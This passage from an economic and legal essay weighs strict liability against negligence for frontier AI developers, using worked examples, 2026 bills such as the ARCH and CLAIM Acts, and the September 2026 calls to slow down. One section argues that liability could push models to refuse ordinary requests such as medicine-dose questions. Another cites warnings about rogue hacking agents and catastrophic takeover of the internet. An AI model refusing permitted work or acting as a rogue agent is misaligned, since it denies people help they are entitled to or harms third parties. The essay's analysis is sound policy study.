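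His reasoning would hurt many AI plaintiffs who seek strict liability. The more convincingly a victim shows that the developer skipped an obvious test, the more her case resembles the leaking valve. But one preventable AI accident does not prove that careful deployment is safe, just as one preventable leak does not prove that careful shipping is. A court would need to know how much harm remains when developers take all reasonable care, and few developers yet have a long enough record to show it.

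Posner also wrote that this area of law treats danger as a property of activities, not substances. A manufacturer does not engage in an abnormally dangerous activity merely because its product becomes dangerous when someone else uses it. A developer that publishes its model's weights could rely on this passage. The comparison with a manufacturer is weaker for a developer that runs the model on its own computers, because the model never leaves the premises and the developer can monitor what people ask it to do.

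### The exemption for common activities

An activity that meets the danger test is still exempt from strict liability if it is common. *A Fundamental Error in the Law of Torts* (Shavell, 2018) shows how broadly courts can read this exemption. Under the Restatement, an activity is common if a large fraction of the community engages in it, as with driving. An activity can also be common if a single company engages in it but its effects are pervasive, as with an electric utility whose wires run everywhere. Courts have found that operating a dam, storing petroleum and displaying fireworks are common.

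Weil argues that training and deploying frontier models are clearly not in common usage, at least with current technology, because they require enormous computing resources. If so, the only remaining dispute is about danger. His argument works well for training, which few companies can afford, but is weaker for deployment, because a developer whose model is in most offices and phones resembles an electric utility. Ramakrishnan adds that dangerous capabilities will spread to many more developers, so even creating them will seem less unusual.

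The exemption for common activities therefore weakens strict liability as deployment grows. Suppose that courts in the base example apply strict liability until the developer reaches 12 units, then decide that its activity is common and switch to negligence. At seven units, the developer earns 245 after damages. At 12 units, it earns 360 because it no longer pays for residual harm, even though the last units lose money. It expands to 12 units, and welfare falls to 120, compared with 225 if negligence had applied from the start. A real developer could not plan this exactly, since what counts as common depends partly on what other companies do, but each developer would gain legal protection as the industry grew.

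Shavell wants courts to drop the exemption for common activities and keep the danger test. He imagines a community in which one person carries on a dangerous activity and strict liability would usefully reduce the risk. If many people take up the same activity, the reason for holding the first person strictly liable applies to each of them. Exempting them is an especially serious mistake because accidents are then frequent.

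He also thinks the exemption has weak historical support. It entered American law through the first Restatement in 1938, and he concludes that the advisers invented it instead of summarising existing cases. He found no other country with the same limit. In the English case of *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), water from a reservoir burst into a neighbour's coal mine, and the House of Lords made the reservoir's owner pay although he was not at fault. English courts have since focused on whether the defendant created an unusually high risk.

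Defenders of the exemption argue, among other things, that people who impose similar risks on one another have no reason to exchange damages. That makes some sense for drivers but little for a developer and a household that loses its water supply, since the household poses no comparable danger to the developer. A better defence is that courts should be slower to discourage common activities because they tend to benefit many people. But the number of people who benefit is a poor guide, because a developer may already collect payment from most of them.

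### Why product liability resembles negligence

Product liability is a less simple route to strict liability than it may appear, even though lawyers often call it strict and a federal judge in *Garcia* accepted that a chatbot could be a product. The manufacturer is liable, however careful it was, when an individual item leaves the factory with a flaw, such as a bottle with a cracked neck. But every user of a model receives the same one, so victims mostly complain about its design.

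Many American courts find a design defective only if a reasonable alternative would have been safer. Under California's standard jury instruction for one version of the design-defect test, jurors weigh the design's benefits against its risks, considering factors that include the feasibility and cost of a safer design. The manufacturer must prove that the benefits are greater, which helps plaintiffs. But a developer that has installed every safeguard worth its cost should usually win, so in the base example it still deploys nine units.

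The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would classify AI systems as products. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, a plaintiff alleging a defective design would have to prove that a reasonable alternative was feasible, though the bill also lists strict liability as a separate ground. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks, has proposed a model state bill, the *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026). It would have courts judge defects by human control, security protocols and testing before deployment, which are all matters of care.

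The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, and member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. Victims must prove that the product was defective, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts may presume a defect, for example if the manufacturer refuses to disclose evidence. A model that meets the safety standard can still cause harm, and the developer pays nothing for that harm. The directive also excuses a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence could cover the unpredictable behaviour that worries Weil most.

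Some product rules come close to strict liability. Under the consumer-expectations test, which some American courts use, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. A chatbot that urges a child to kill himself would probably count as defective, however much safety testing its developer had done. Suppose half the residual harm in the base example comes from obvious malfunctions like this, and the developer always pays for them. The developer then expects to pay 10 per unit and deploys eight units. Welfare is 240, so a rule that covers half the harm achieves three-quarters of what full strict liability would.

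But a test of consumers' expectations offers little to strangers, who had no expectations of the product. Product liability also requires a sale or other commercial distribution. Ramakrishnan points out that it would not apply if a thief stole an unreleased model, or if a model that a company used only internally hurt somebody outside the company. The EU directive also excludes strangers that are organisations, because only individuals can claim under it. A hospital attacked by criminals would therefore recover nothing.

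Treating an AI agent like an employee would not solve the problem either. Employers must pay for their employees' torts even when they are not at fault themselves, but an employee usually has to be negligent to commit a tort. If courts applied the same rule to agents, the developer would pay nothing for harm done by an agent that had behaved with reasonable care.

### Benefits that developers cannot charge for

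The strongest objection to strict liability is that it makes developers pay for all the harm they cause others, even though they are not paid for all the benefits they provide. Jeonghyun Kim showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence When the Injurer's Activity Involves Positive Externalities* (2006) that negligence can work better than strict liability when an activity has these unpaid, or "externalised", benefits. Ramakrishnan thinks the objection is especially strong for frontier AI, because technologies with many uses tend to benefit many people who never pay for them.

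Suppose each unit in the base example brings outsiders a benefit of 20, which exactly offsets its residual harm. The best number of units is now nine. A developer under negligence deploys nine, because it ignores both the harm and the benefit. Under strict liability it still deploys seven, and society loses 20.

More generally, let b be the outside benefit per unit. A developer under negligence ignores a net harm of r − b, while one under strict liability ignores a benefit of b. By the same triangle as before, the losses are

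negligence: (r − b)²/(2k)

strict liability: b²/(2k).

Negligence does better whenever b is greater than r/2.

| Outside benefit per unit | Best number of units | Loss under negligence (9 units) | Loss under strict liability (7 units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 20 | 0 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 11.25 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 | 9 | 0 | 20 |
| 40 | 11 | 20 | 80 |

In the last row, even negligence produces too little deployment, and the developer would need a subsidy to reach the best level.

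This calculation assumes the developer pays damages for all the residual harm under strict liability. In practice, many victims will not discover which model was involved, or will decide a lawsuit isn't worth the trouble. If the developer pays for only half the harm, or 10 per unit, it deploys eight units. Strict liability then does better than negligence until the outside benefit reaches 15, instead of 10. Incomplete enforcement gives the developer a crude discount for benefits it cannot charge for, but nobody chose the discount and it may go to the wrong uses.

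The objection is also overstated if it counts every benefit of AI as an outside benefit. A law firm that saves money with a model pays the developer for access, so at least part of that gain already appears in the developer's calculation. By contrast, a student who learns from a free chatbot pays the developer nothing, and neither do people who later benefit from a scientific discovery. A benefit does not belong in b to the extent that the developer would earn more if that benefit doubled.

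The benefits that developers don't capture may also come more from inventing a model than from serving another million people with it. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, estimated in 2004 that innovators had captured only about 2% of the social value of American innovations since 1948. If AI is similar, strict liability could discourage valuable research. But the figure is an average over whole inventions, so it is weak evidence about the benefit of further deployment. Evidence that AI has been enormously useful could therefore support exempting some training from strict liability without showing that wider deployment should also be exempt.

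### What a model would refuse to do

Strict liability would also influence which answers developers allow their models to give. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a user asking about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses the answer to harm himself, but earns nothing extra when a parent uses it to avoid an overdose, it has a reason to make the model refuse too often. It might also prefer business customers to the general public, because some members of the public have mental health problems that make an expensive accident more likely.

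An older answer to such worries is that a business that cannot pay for the damage it does ought to close. The judge in *Powell v. Fall* (1880), an English case about a steam engine, said roughly this about dangerous machines. This is persuasive if the owner receives all the benefit, but if outsiders receive much of it, a worthwhile business can fail because it has to pay for the losses it causes them and cannot charge for the benefits it gives them.

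Weil replies that governments should encourage these benefits directly, through grants, tax credits and prizes. Shavell agrees that strict liability with a subsidy is the right solution in principle. In the base example, a subsidy of 20 per unit would bring a developer under strict liability back to nine units. Victims would receive 180 in damages and the government would pay the developer 180, so taxpayers would in effect compensate the victims. Unlike negligence, this arrangement would still reward the developer for any extra reduction in harm.

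Ramakrishnan thinks the subsidy would have to be impossibly precise. Suppose the developer sells access in two markets, each with the same demand and costs as in the base example. In the first, for routine office work, there is no residual harm and no outside benefit. In the second, for computer security, each unit causes residual harm of 20 and brings outsiders a benefit of 20. Negligence produces the best outcome, nine units in each market. Strict liability produces nine units for office work and seven for security, at a loss of 20. If the government then pays a subsidy of 10 on every unit, the average outside benefit, the developer sells ten units for office work and eight for security. The loss falls to 10, but the government is now subsidizing office work that has no outside benefit.

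This disadvantage would be smaller if strict liability applied only to the most dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens, where residual harm may be large compared with any outside benefit. Ramakrishnan objects that lawmakers would struggle to define these capabilities. An AI system that can attack a power grid by itself is plainly dangerous, but one that can find faults in complicated software is useful to attackers and defenders alike. To draw the line, a court would have to weigh risks against benefits, much as it does in a negligence case. A legislature could avoid some of this difficulty by defining the harm instead of the capability.

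If the objection were correct, models would refuse more and more ordinary requests, and companies would leave markets that brought them little revenue but many lawsuits, without a matching fall in injuries. If deployment instead kept growing at the same pace because few victims collected damages, strict liability would have failed by deterring too little.

### Open weights

The externalised-benefit argument is strongest for models whose weights anyone can download, because their developers may receive some publicity and free improvements but collect nothing from most users. Suppose that publishing a model's weights is worth 50 to the developer, causes expected harm of 80 and brings other people benefits worth 200. Society would gain 170, but under strict liability the developer would lose 30, so it would keep the weights private. If other people gained only 20, the developer would still lose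 30 and keep the weights private, but that would be the right outcome because publication would leave society 10 worse off.

Some of the outside benefits of an open model concern safety, since it helps independent researchers and lets defenders look for weaknesses in their own software. Ramakrishnan argues that these advantages will matter more once many models have dangerous abilities, because withholding any one model will do less to stop attackers. However, nobody can recall an open model, so residual harm may be unusually high. In *Strict liability is gaining traction*, the journalist Jeremy Kahn (2026) warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI. He adds that it might push AI companies into their customers' businesses, presumably because a company that pays for its customers' accidents would prefer to control the final product.

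Strict liability could also have the opposite effect on open weights. The developer has no logs of how downloaded copies are used, so victims of an attacker who used one may never find out which model it was. A developer that expects to pay for every harm traced to its models therefore has a reason to publish the weights. Negligence law gives developers the same reason, but a court can treat the choice of a riskier form of release as negligent. Under pure strict liability, how the developer released the model makes no difference unless the victim can first trace the harm.

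### Proposals in 2026

Liability became a popular answer to AI risk in Washington during the autumn of 2026. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that making creators liable was the best way to guarantee safety. Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law works better than new rules. Weil disagrees that existing law is enough, warning that an AI agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

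Proposals to change the law differ in how much they would affect scale. The most direct is the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, which Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released as a discussion draft on 7 October. It would make it easier for third parties to sue over harm done by developers' agents, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. A developer would then have a reason to run fewer agents, or to give them less freedom, whenever the expected damages exceeded the value of the extra work.

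On 29 September, Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a narrower bill on hacking by AI agents. Reports differ about what a victim would have to prove. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. Stanciuc describes a duty to put reasonable limits on models' hacking skills. The difference matters because recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk, which is harder to prove than negligence. Under either version, a developer that sensibly limited its models' hacking skills could run as many agents as it liked.

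Reports also differ on the bill's progress. Roll Call described it on 1 October as a plan, but Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, wrote later that day that the senators had introduced it. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (ARCH Act) of July 2026 is a template for state legislatures. It declares the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous, which would settle the argument about common usage in any state that adopted it. Developers would be liable for catastrophic harm regardless of fault, and could not use a model's unexpected behavior as a defense. The act applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and exempts independent businesses that only use or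 resell one.

| Proposal | Harm covered | What a victim must show about fault | Decisions it would affect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | Catastrophes, including 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage within a year | Nothing | Training, release, open weights and breadth of use | Model state bill |
| Hawley and Murphy bill | Hacking by AI agents | Recklessness or a lack of reasonable limits; reports differ | Design of agents and how users deploy them | Announced in September 2026; reports differ on whether it was introduced by 1 October |
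| CLAIM Act | Harm done by developers' agents | Nothing | Number of agents and their autonomy | Discussion draft |

The proposed Senate duty of care, which requires reasonable steps, would add no price on residual harm.

The ARCH Act's threshold for strict liability is 100 deaths, counted either from a single event or, unusually, across all of a developer's models over any twelve months. If a chatbot contributed to one death a year for every ten million users, its developer would reach that threshold at a billion users. Strict liability under the Act would therefore begin when deployment became very large, whereas the common-usage exemption could end it at that point.

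A fixed threshold can lead developers to deploy too little. Suppose that strict liability in the base example applied only when total expected harm exceeded 100, the level it reaches at five units. The developer would stop at five, because it would earn 325 there and pay nothing for residual harm, compared with 245 if it deployed seven units and paid for all the residual harm. Welfare would be 225, no better than under negligence. Real developers cannot predict deaths so precisely, but if the threshold were distorting their choices, several would limit their services to stay just below it and dispute which deaths counted.

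The act is stricter on open weights than on ordinary release in some respects and more lenient in others. A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes caused by any copy or descendant of the model, but only for five years. That limit makes the risk easier to insure, but the weights remain available after it expires. The clause also refers to a "high-capability" model, which the act never properly defines, so courts would have to decide whether it means the same as a frontier model.

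Because the ARCH Act covers only catastrophes, it would not make developers pay for most everyday harm, such as ordinary fraud or isolated injuries. If such harm made up three-quarters of the residual harm in the base example, the developer would expect to pay 5 per unit and would deploy 8.5 units. The act would restrain scale much more if catastrophes made up most of the harm and developers expected to be able to pay for them.

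## Checking whether the developer can pay and whether rivals fill the gap

Strict liability limits the scale of deployment only if the developer expects to pay the damages, and it reduces total harm only if rivals do not replace what the developer withdraws. The base example has so far assumed both conditions, but a catastrophe could cost more than the developer owns, and some rivals are beyond the reach of American courts.

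### When the developer cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages for the harm it might cause. For example, an electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear power station that could cause billions of dollars in losses. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell describes someone with assets of $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. This person treats the accident as if it would cost $30,000, the most he can lose, so he may take too little care. Under strict liability, he may also do too much of the risky activity.

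Shavell shows that a shortage of assets weakens the incentive to take care, and more so under strict liability than under negligence. Under strict liability, a precaution only makes a payment less likely, which is worth little if the company has few assets to pay with. But a company that meets the standard of care under negligence owes nothing, so it may take full care even if its assets are smaller than the harm it might cause.

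Suppose the developer in the base example can pay only 30% of any harm. A careless unit causes expected harm of 40, so under strict liability the developer pays 12. A careful unit causes expected harm of 20, so the developer pays 6 in damages plus 10 for precautions, or 16 in total. It therefore takes no care and deploys 8.8 units, and welfare is 140.8. Under negligence, a careless unit still costs the developer 12, but a careful unit costs it only 10 because a careful developer pays no damages. It therefore takes care and deploys nine units, and welfare is 225.

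Let s be the share of harm that the developer can pay. It takes care if

strict liability: 10 + 20s < 40s, so s must exceed 50%

negligence: 10 < 40s, so s must exceed 25%.

| Share of harm the developer can pay | Strict liability: care, units, welfare | Negligence: care, units, welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | None, 9.6, 115.2 | None, 9.6, 115.2 |
| 30% | None, 8.8, 140.8 | Reasonable, 9, 225 |
| 60% | Reasonable, 7.8, 241.8 | Reasonable, 9, 225 |
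| 100% | Reasonable, 7, 245 | Reasonable, 9, 225 |

Strict liability does better when the developer can pay more than half the harm, and negligence does better when it can pay 25% to 50%. Below 25%, the developer ignores the standard of care and the two rules have the same effect. A small error about the developer's finances can matter a great deal near 50%, because welfare under strict liability drops from 240 to 160 there as the developer stops taking care.

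The 25% threshold assumes that a careless developer is liable for all the harm it causes. If courts charged it only for the 20 per unit that care would have prevented, a developer able to pay 30% would expect to pay 6 per unit for carelessness, less than the cost of care. It would not take care and would deploy 9.4 units, and welfare would fall to 122.2. The threshold under negligence would then be 50%, the same as under strict liability.

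Courts may not separate the two kinds of harm so precisely. Ramakrishnan cites *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which Judge Guido Calabresi allowed courts to infer causation when an act was negligent because it made a type of accident more likely, and that type of accident then happened. Under this approach, a careless developer would often pay for more than the harm that care would have prevented, and negligence would keep more of its advantage.

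The advantage also depends on whether precautions cost money. Shavell assumed for convenience that they take effort and do not reduce the money available for damages. A later article, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that strict liability can produce more care than negligence if precautions cost money. A likely reason is that a company that goes bankrupt would have lost the money anyway, so its victims bear some of the cost of its precautions. This matters little if bankruptcy is unlikely, because a 1% chance of bankruptcy lowers the effective cost of a precaution by about 1%.

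### A catastrophe larger than the company

Ramakrishnan argues that the risk of insolvency favours a negligence rule. He imagines a developer with assets of $5 billion whose model could cause $200 billion of harm. The developer can choose among three safety regimes, each costing more than the last and leaving less risk. The table gives the costs in millions of dollars.

| Safety regime | Cost of the regime | Remaining risk | Total expected cost to society | Developer's expected cost under strict liability |
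|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 |

The comprehensive regime is best for society. Moving up to it from the advanced regime costs $150 million and prevents $800 million in expected harm, so the Hand formula requires it. But the developer can lose only $5 billion in an accident. Under strict liability, the basic regime costs the developer $10 million plus 1% of $5 billion, or $60 million, which is less than either of the stricter regimes would cost it.

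Ramakrishnan says that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt both stricter regimes, depending on how closely the court's standard follows the reductions in risk. His figures support this only for the advanced regime. If the court requires that regime, the developer complies, because compliance costs $50 million and it expects to lose $60 million otherwise. If the court requires the comprehensive regime, the developer would rather adopt the basic one and risk its assets than spend $200 million. Changing how the court judges reasonable care would not change this, because the basic regime's expected cost to the developer is at most $60 million, even if it would lose every lawsuit.

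A court that knew the developer's finances could therefore do better by requiring less care than the Hand formula does. If it required the advanced regime, the total expected cost would be $1,050 million. Requiring the comprehensive regime would lead the developer to choose the basic one instead, raising the total to $2,010 million. Shavell's earlier argument for a standard slightly above the Hand formula applied to injurers that could pay. In this example, the developer would obey a comprehensive standard under negligence only if its assets exceeded $30 billion, and would choose that regime under strict liability only if they exceeded $37.5 billion.

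A negligence rule may also give a company's lawyers a stronger case for spending on safety. Ramakrishnan suggests that a general counsel can tell executives that good testing and safeguards offer some protection from ruin. Under strict liability, the company would owe the same damages however well it had prepared, so the lawyers' case would be weaker.

But neither rule does much to limit scale when a catastrophe would exceed the developer's assets. In a simpler example, Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion in damage. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it chooses the more profitable release. If wider deployment makes such a disaster larger but no more likely, the developer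 expects to pay nothing for the added damage.

### What today's developers could afford

Whether a developer can pay depends on the size of the accident. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public after two profitable quarters, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026). Such a company could probably pay for a loss of $1 billion, one of the thresholds for a catastrophic risk in California's SB 53.

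The $200 billion loss in Ramakrishnan's example is 200 times larger, and a company that has only recently become profitable might not survive it. Developers themselves warn of losses on that scale. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) quotes a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months and cause "hundreds of billions of dollars in damage".

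Revenue is only a rough guide to what a developer could pay in damages, since the company needs most of it for other bills. If investors still expected large profits, the developer could raise the money by selling new shares, so an unprofitable developer is not necessarily judgment-proof. But a catastrophe might drive away investors and customers. Suppliers and lenders would then compete with victims for the developer's remaining assets, and lenders with collateral would generally collect first.

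Developers also differ greatly in how much they could pay. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024. A liability rule could therefore make Google act on risks that a new company with few assets would ignore.

Insurance would cover only part of the damages from the largest accidents. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview, Weil said he understood that current policies tend to cover at most about $10 billion. At $10 million a life, roughly the figure American regulators use, a policy of that size would cover about 1,000 deaths.

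Even a rich developer can have as little incentive to prevent harm as one that pays for only 30% of the harm it causes. Suppose a developer can pay up to $60 billion. A quarter of its expected harm comes from ordinary accidents, which it can pay for in full. The other three-quarters comes from a small chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, of which it could pay for only 6%. The developer would then pay for about 30% of its expected harm. If the two dangers need different precautions, it has a strong reason to prevent the ordinary accidents but little reason to prevent the catastrophe.

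Judging whether a developer can pay therefore requires estimating how much of its expected harm comes from accidents it couldn't afford. Someone who looks only at profits may call a developer judgment-proof when it could easily pay for most accidents, while revenue alone may suggest that it could pay for a catastrophe when it couldn't. One sign that a liability rule was failing because developers lacked assets would be dangerous projects moving into subsidiaries or start-ups with few assets, as seems to have happened in some hazardous industries.

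Shavell suggests extending liability to parent companies and others that have assets of their own and can control the injurer. For AI, these might include a large investor that helps decide when a model is ready for release. Compulsory insurance is another possible remedy. Shavell says in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) that it can improve decisions about whether to engage in a harmful activity at all.

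### Making developers pay for near misses

No court can collect full damages for a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making developers pay for these risks when their systems cause smaller accidents that could have been much worse. If the developer could afford the damages for such an accident, a jury would add punitive damages for the larger harm that the developer had risked. The amount would depend on how much uninsurable risk the deployment created and how much precautions against the actual accident would also reduce that risk.

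In the AXRP interview, Weil imagines a system that has a 0.01% chance of killing a million people and a 0.0001% chance of causing human extinction. At $10 million a life, the first risk has an expected cost of $1 billion. The second has an expected cost of $80 billion, even if a court counts only the 8 billion people now alive. If the developer expects 100 smaller accidents, the court should add $810 million to the damages for each. If the developer expects only one, the court should add the whole $81 billion to the damages for that accident, which the developer might also be unable to pay.

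In the base example, punitive damages could restore the effect of strict liability. Suppose 30% of the harm comes from ordinary accidents, for which the developer can pay, and the rest from catastrophes, for which it would pay nothing. With reasonable care, it expects to pay 6 per unit. If courts made it pay three and a third times the harm from each ordinary accident, it would expect to pay 20 per unit. It would then take care and deploy seven units, the best number for society.

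This works only if preventing ordinary accidents also prevents catastrophes. Suppose a filter costing 2 per unit stopped every ordinary accident but no catastrophes. The developer would buy the filter, skip the other precautions and never pay damages. It would deploy 9.8 units, each with an expected catastrophic harm of 28, and welfare would be 205.8. If it used both the filter and the other precautions and deployed 7.4 units, welfare would be 273.8.

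In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that companies might eliminate these warning shots without reducing the catastrophic risk much. He would therefore reserve large punitive awards for accidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. This would stop courts from adding large sums to the damages for accidents that a filter could prevent, but the developer would still pay nothing for the catastrophic risk. Weil also concedes that the scheme would work poorly if developers expected warning shots to be rare. If a danger caused no smaller accidents before a catastrophe, courts would have no earlier case in which to charge the developer for it.

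Juries would have to estimate the risk of something that did not happen, after hearing experts who disagree. Weil thinks their estimates could be rough as long as they were not systematically too high or too low, because developers respond to the average award they expect. This is a good answer to random differences between juries, but if the most respected experts overestimated or underestimated the risk, many juries would make the same mistake.

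American law also limits punitive damages. Weil notes that plaintiffs must show malice or recklessness to obtain them, and that the Constitution restricts their ratio to ordinary damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be valid. An extra $810 million for an accident that caused $10 million of harm would be 81 times the ordinary damages.

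The recklessness requirement is an even greater obstacle to controlling scale. A developer that takes all reasonable care is not reckless, so it would pay no punitive damages for the remaining risk unless the law changed. Harvard College (2026) announced a February talk in which Weil was to present punitive damages as part of a larger scheme, along with strict liability and insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities.

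Weil's proposal could also discourage developers from investigating near misses. Ramakrishnan warns that when a company studies the risks of its products, it may create evidence that helps plaintiffs win punitive damages. Under the proposal, an internal report on how close an accident came to disaster could add more to the damages than any other document in the case. If developers reported fewer near misses while independent testers kept finding the same dangerous behaviour, the developers would probably be hiding the problem or choosing not to look for it.

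### When rivals supply what the developer withdraws

Even if a developer can pay, deploying less may not reduce total harm, because some customers will turn to rivals. In the base example, strict liability removes two units, each with a residual harm of 20, preventing 40 of harm. If careless rivals beyond the court's reach supply just one of those units, with an expected harm of 40, they add as much harm as the developer avoids.

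More generally, let d be the share of withdrawn units that rivals replace, and let m be the expected harm from each replacement. Total harm falls only if

d × m < r.

With r at 20 and m at 40, total harm falls only if rivals replace fewer than half of the withdrawn units. If rivals were as careful as the developer, total harm would fall unless they replaced every unit.

Strict liability may still raise welfare when total harm stays the same. If the replacement unit goes to the displaced customers who value it most, it is worth 25 to them, and welfare is 230, compared with 225 under negligence. But a government that ignores that benefit because the customers and the rival are abroad will calculate welfare as 205 and prefer negligence. Two governments that agree about the harm could therefore prefer different rules.

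A rival in the same country would usually face the same liability, so it would also have reason to deploy less. Weil (2024) explains in *The limits of liability* that foreign developers can still be liable for injuries in a country with strong liability law, but victims may be unable to collect if the developer has few assets there. AI development may also move to countries with weaker rules. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments, though these would help only if the countries with the most dangerous rivals signed them.

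The argument about rivals is weaker for training than for deployment. A customer who loses access to one model can switch to another existing model, but a rival cannot immediately train a model as capable as the leader's. Weil notes that publishing details of a model can help other developers catch up, which may push the leaders to move faster. A leader that slowed down would have fewer advances to publish, so its rivals might slow down too.

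If rivals were replacing withdrawn services, use of the rivals' services would rise soon after the withdrawal, mainly among customers who had lost access. If use rose just as fast in markets where no services had been withdrawn, the liability rule would probably not be the cause.

### The September 2026 calls to slow down

Competition can also discourage a developer from slowing down voluntarily. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement in July 2026 acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. In it, they also asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

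On 12 September, Amodei made a similar appeal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that developers should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Three rivals supported him within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). They were Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer SpaceXAI; Sam Altman of OpenAI; and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, who said that the details still needed work.

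According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei wanted leading developers to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed to doing so on its own, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. Amodei also hoped that developers, with help from democratic governments, would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. He suggested that the United States and its adversaries might eventually agree on a "speed limit" for self-improving AI systems. These proposals concern the pace of development and the care that developers take, and would not directly limit the number of users.

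Amodei also argues, in the essay Berkowitz quotes, that if democracies slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead and create a serious security risk. If he is right, American developers can slow down safely only while they are ahead, so the value of the policy depends on estimating their lead accurately. Developers who want to keep moving quickly have an incentive to understate it.

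American antitrust law may restrict agreements between competitors to produce less or improve their products more slowly. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that Amodei asked the government to mediate, or at least enable, talks between developers. He wanted "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to start work on safety.

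On 18 September, four people who paid for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They argued that the companies had illegally agreed to slow development, and that this would make the subscriptions less valuable. They did not object to a company slowing down on its own, according to Huamani.

The plaintiffs must prove that the companies made an agreement, and public support for an essay may not be enough. A firm agreement on a common limit would be easier to challenge, even if its purpose was safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because antitrust law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is unreasonable.

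Antitrust law and tort economics can lead to opposite judgments about the same reduction in output. In the base example, cutting output from nine units to seven takes a service away from willing customers but raises welfare by 20. But competitors allowed to agree on output would have a reason to choose the most profitable level, whatever harm remained. This supports keeping any antitrust exemption narrow, so that it covers sharing safety research but not agreements on prices or on how many customers each company serves.

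Critics of the exemption doubted the companies' motives. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition can make the risks worse but questioned whether the industry should regulate itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. David Sacks challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, their proposal would look like an attempt to shape regulation in their favour.

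In the base example, a developer under a negligence rule that voluntarily stopped at seven units would lose only 20 of its 405 in profit and prevent 40 of harm. A real developer might lose much more, because customers who switched to a rival might never return and investors might follow them. Investors did react to the September appeals. Rozen reports that shares in AI-related companies fell worldwide the following Monday.

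*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and described steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily. A law imposing the same limit on every American developer would reduce the antitrust problem, because the companies would not need to agree on a limit. Foreign rivals could still supply some of what American developers withdrew.

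## What drugs, vaccines and medical devices show

The case for each liability rule has so far rested largely on a model with invented figures. Companies that make drugs, vaccines and medical devices have faced lawsuits for decades. Economists have studied how these companies responded, but much of the research has little bearing on activity levels. If injuries per patient fall after a wave of suits, companies have probably taken more care. Liability has reduced activity only if companies sell fewer doses, launch fewer products or leave the business.

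Opponents of product liability say it raises prices and keeps useful drugs off the market, while supporters say it uncovers hidden dangers. RAND's *Economic Effects of Product Liability and Other Litigation* finds no empirical evidence that any of these effects is universal or outweighs the others. Particular episodes are more informative than the general debate.

### Childhood vaccines in the 1980s

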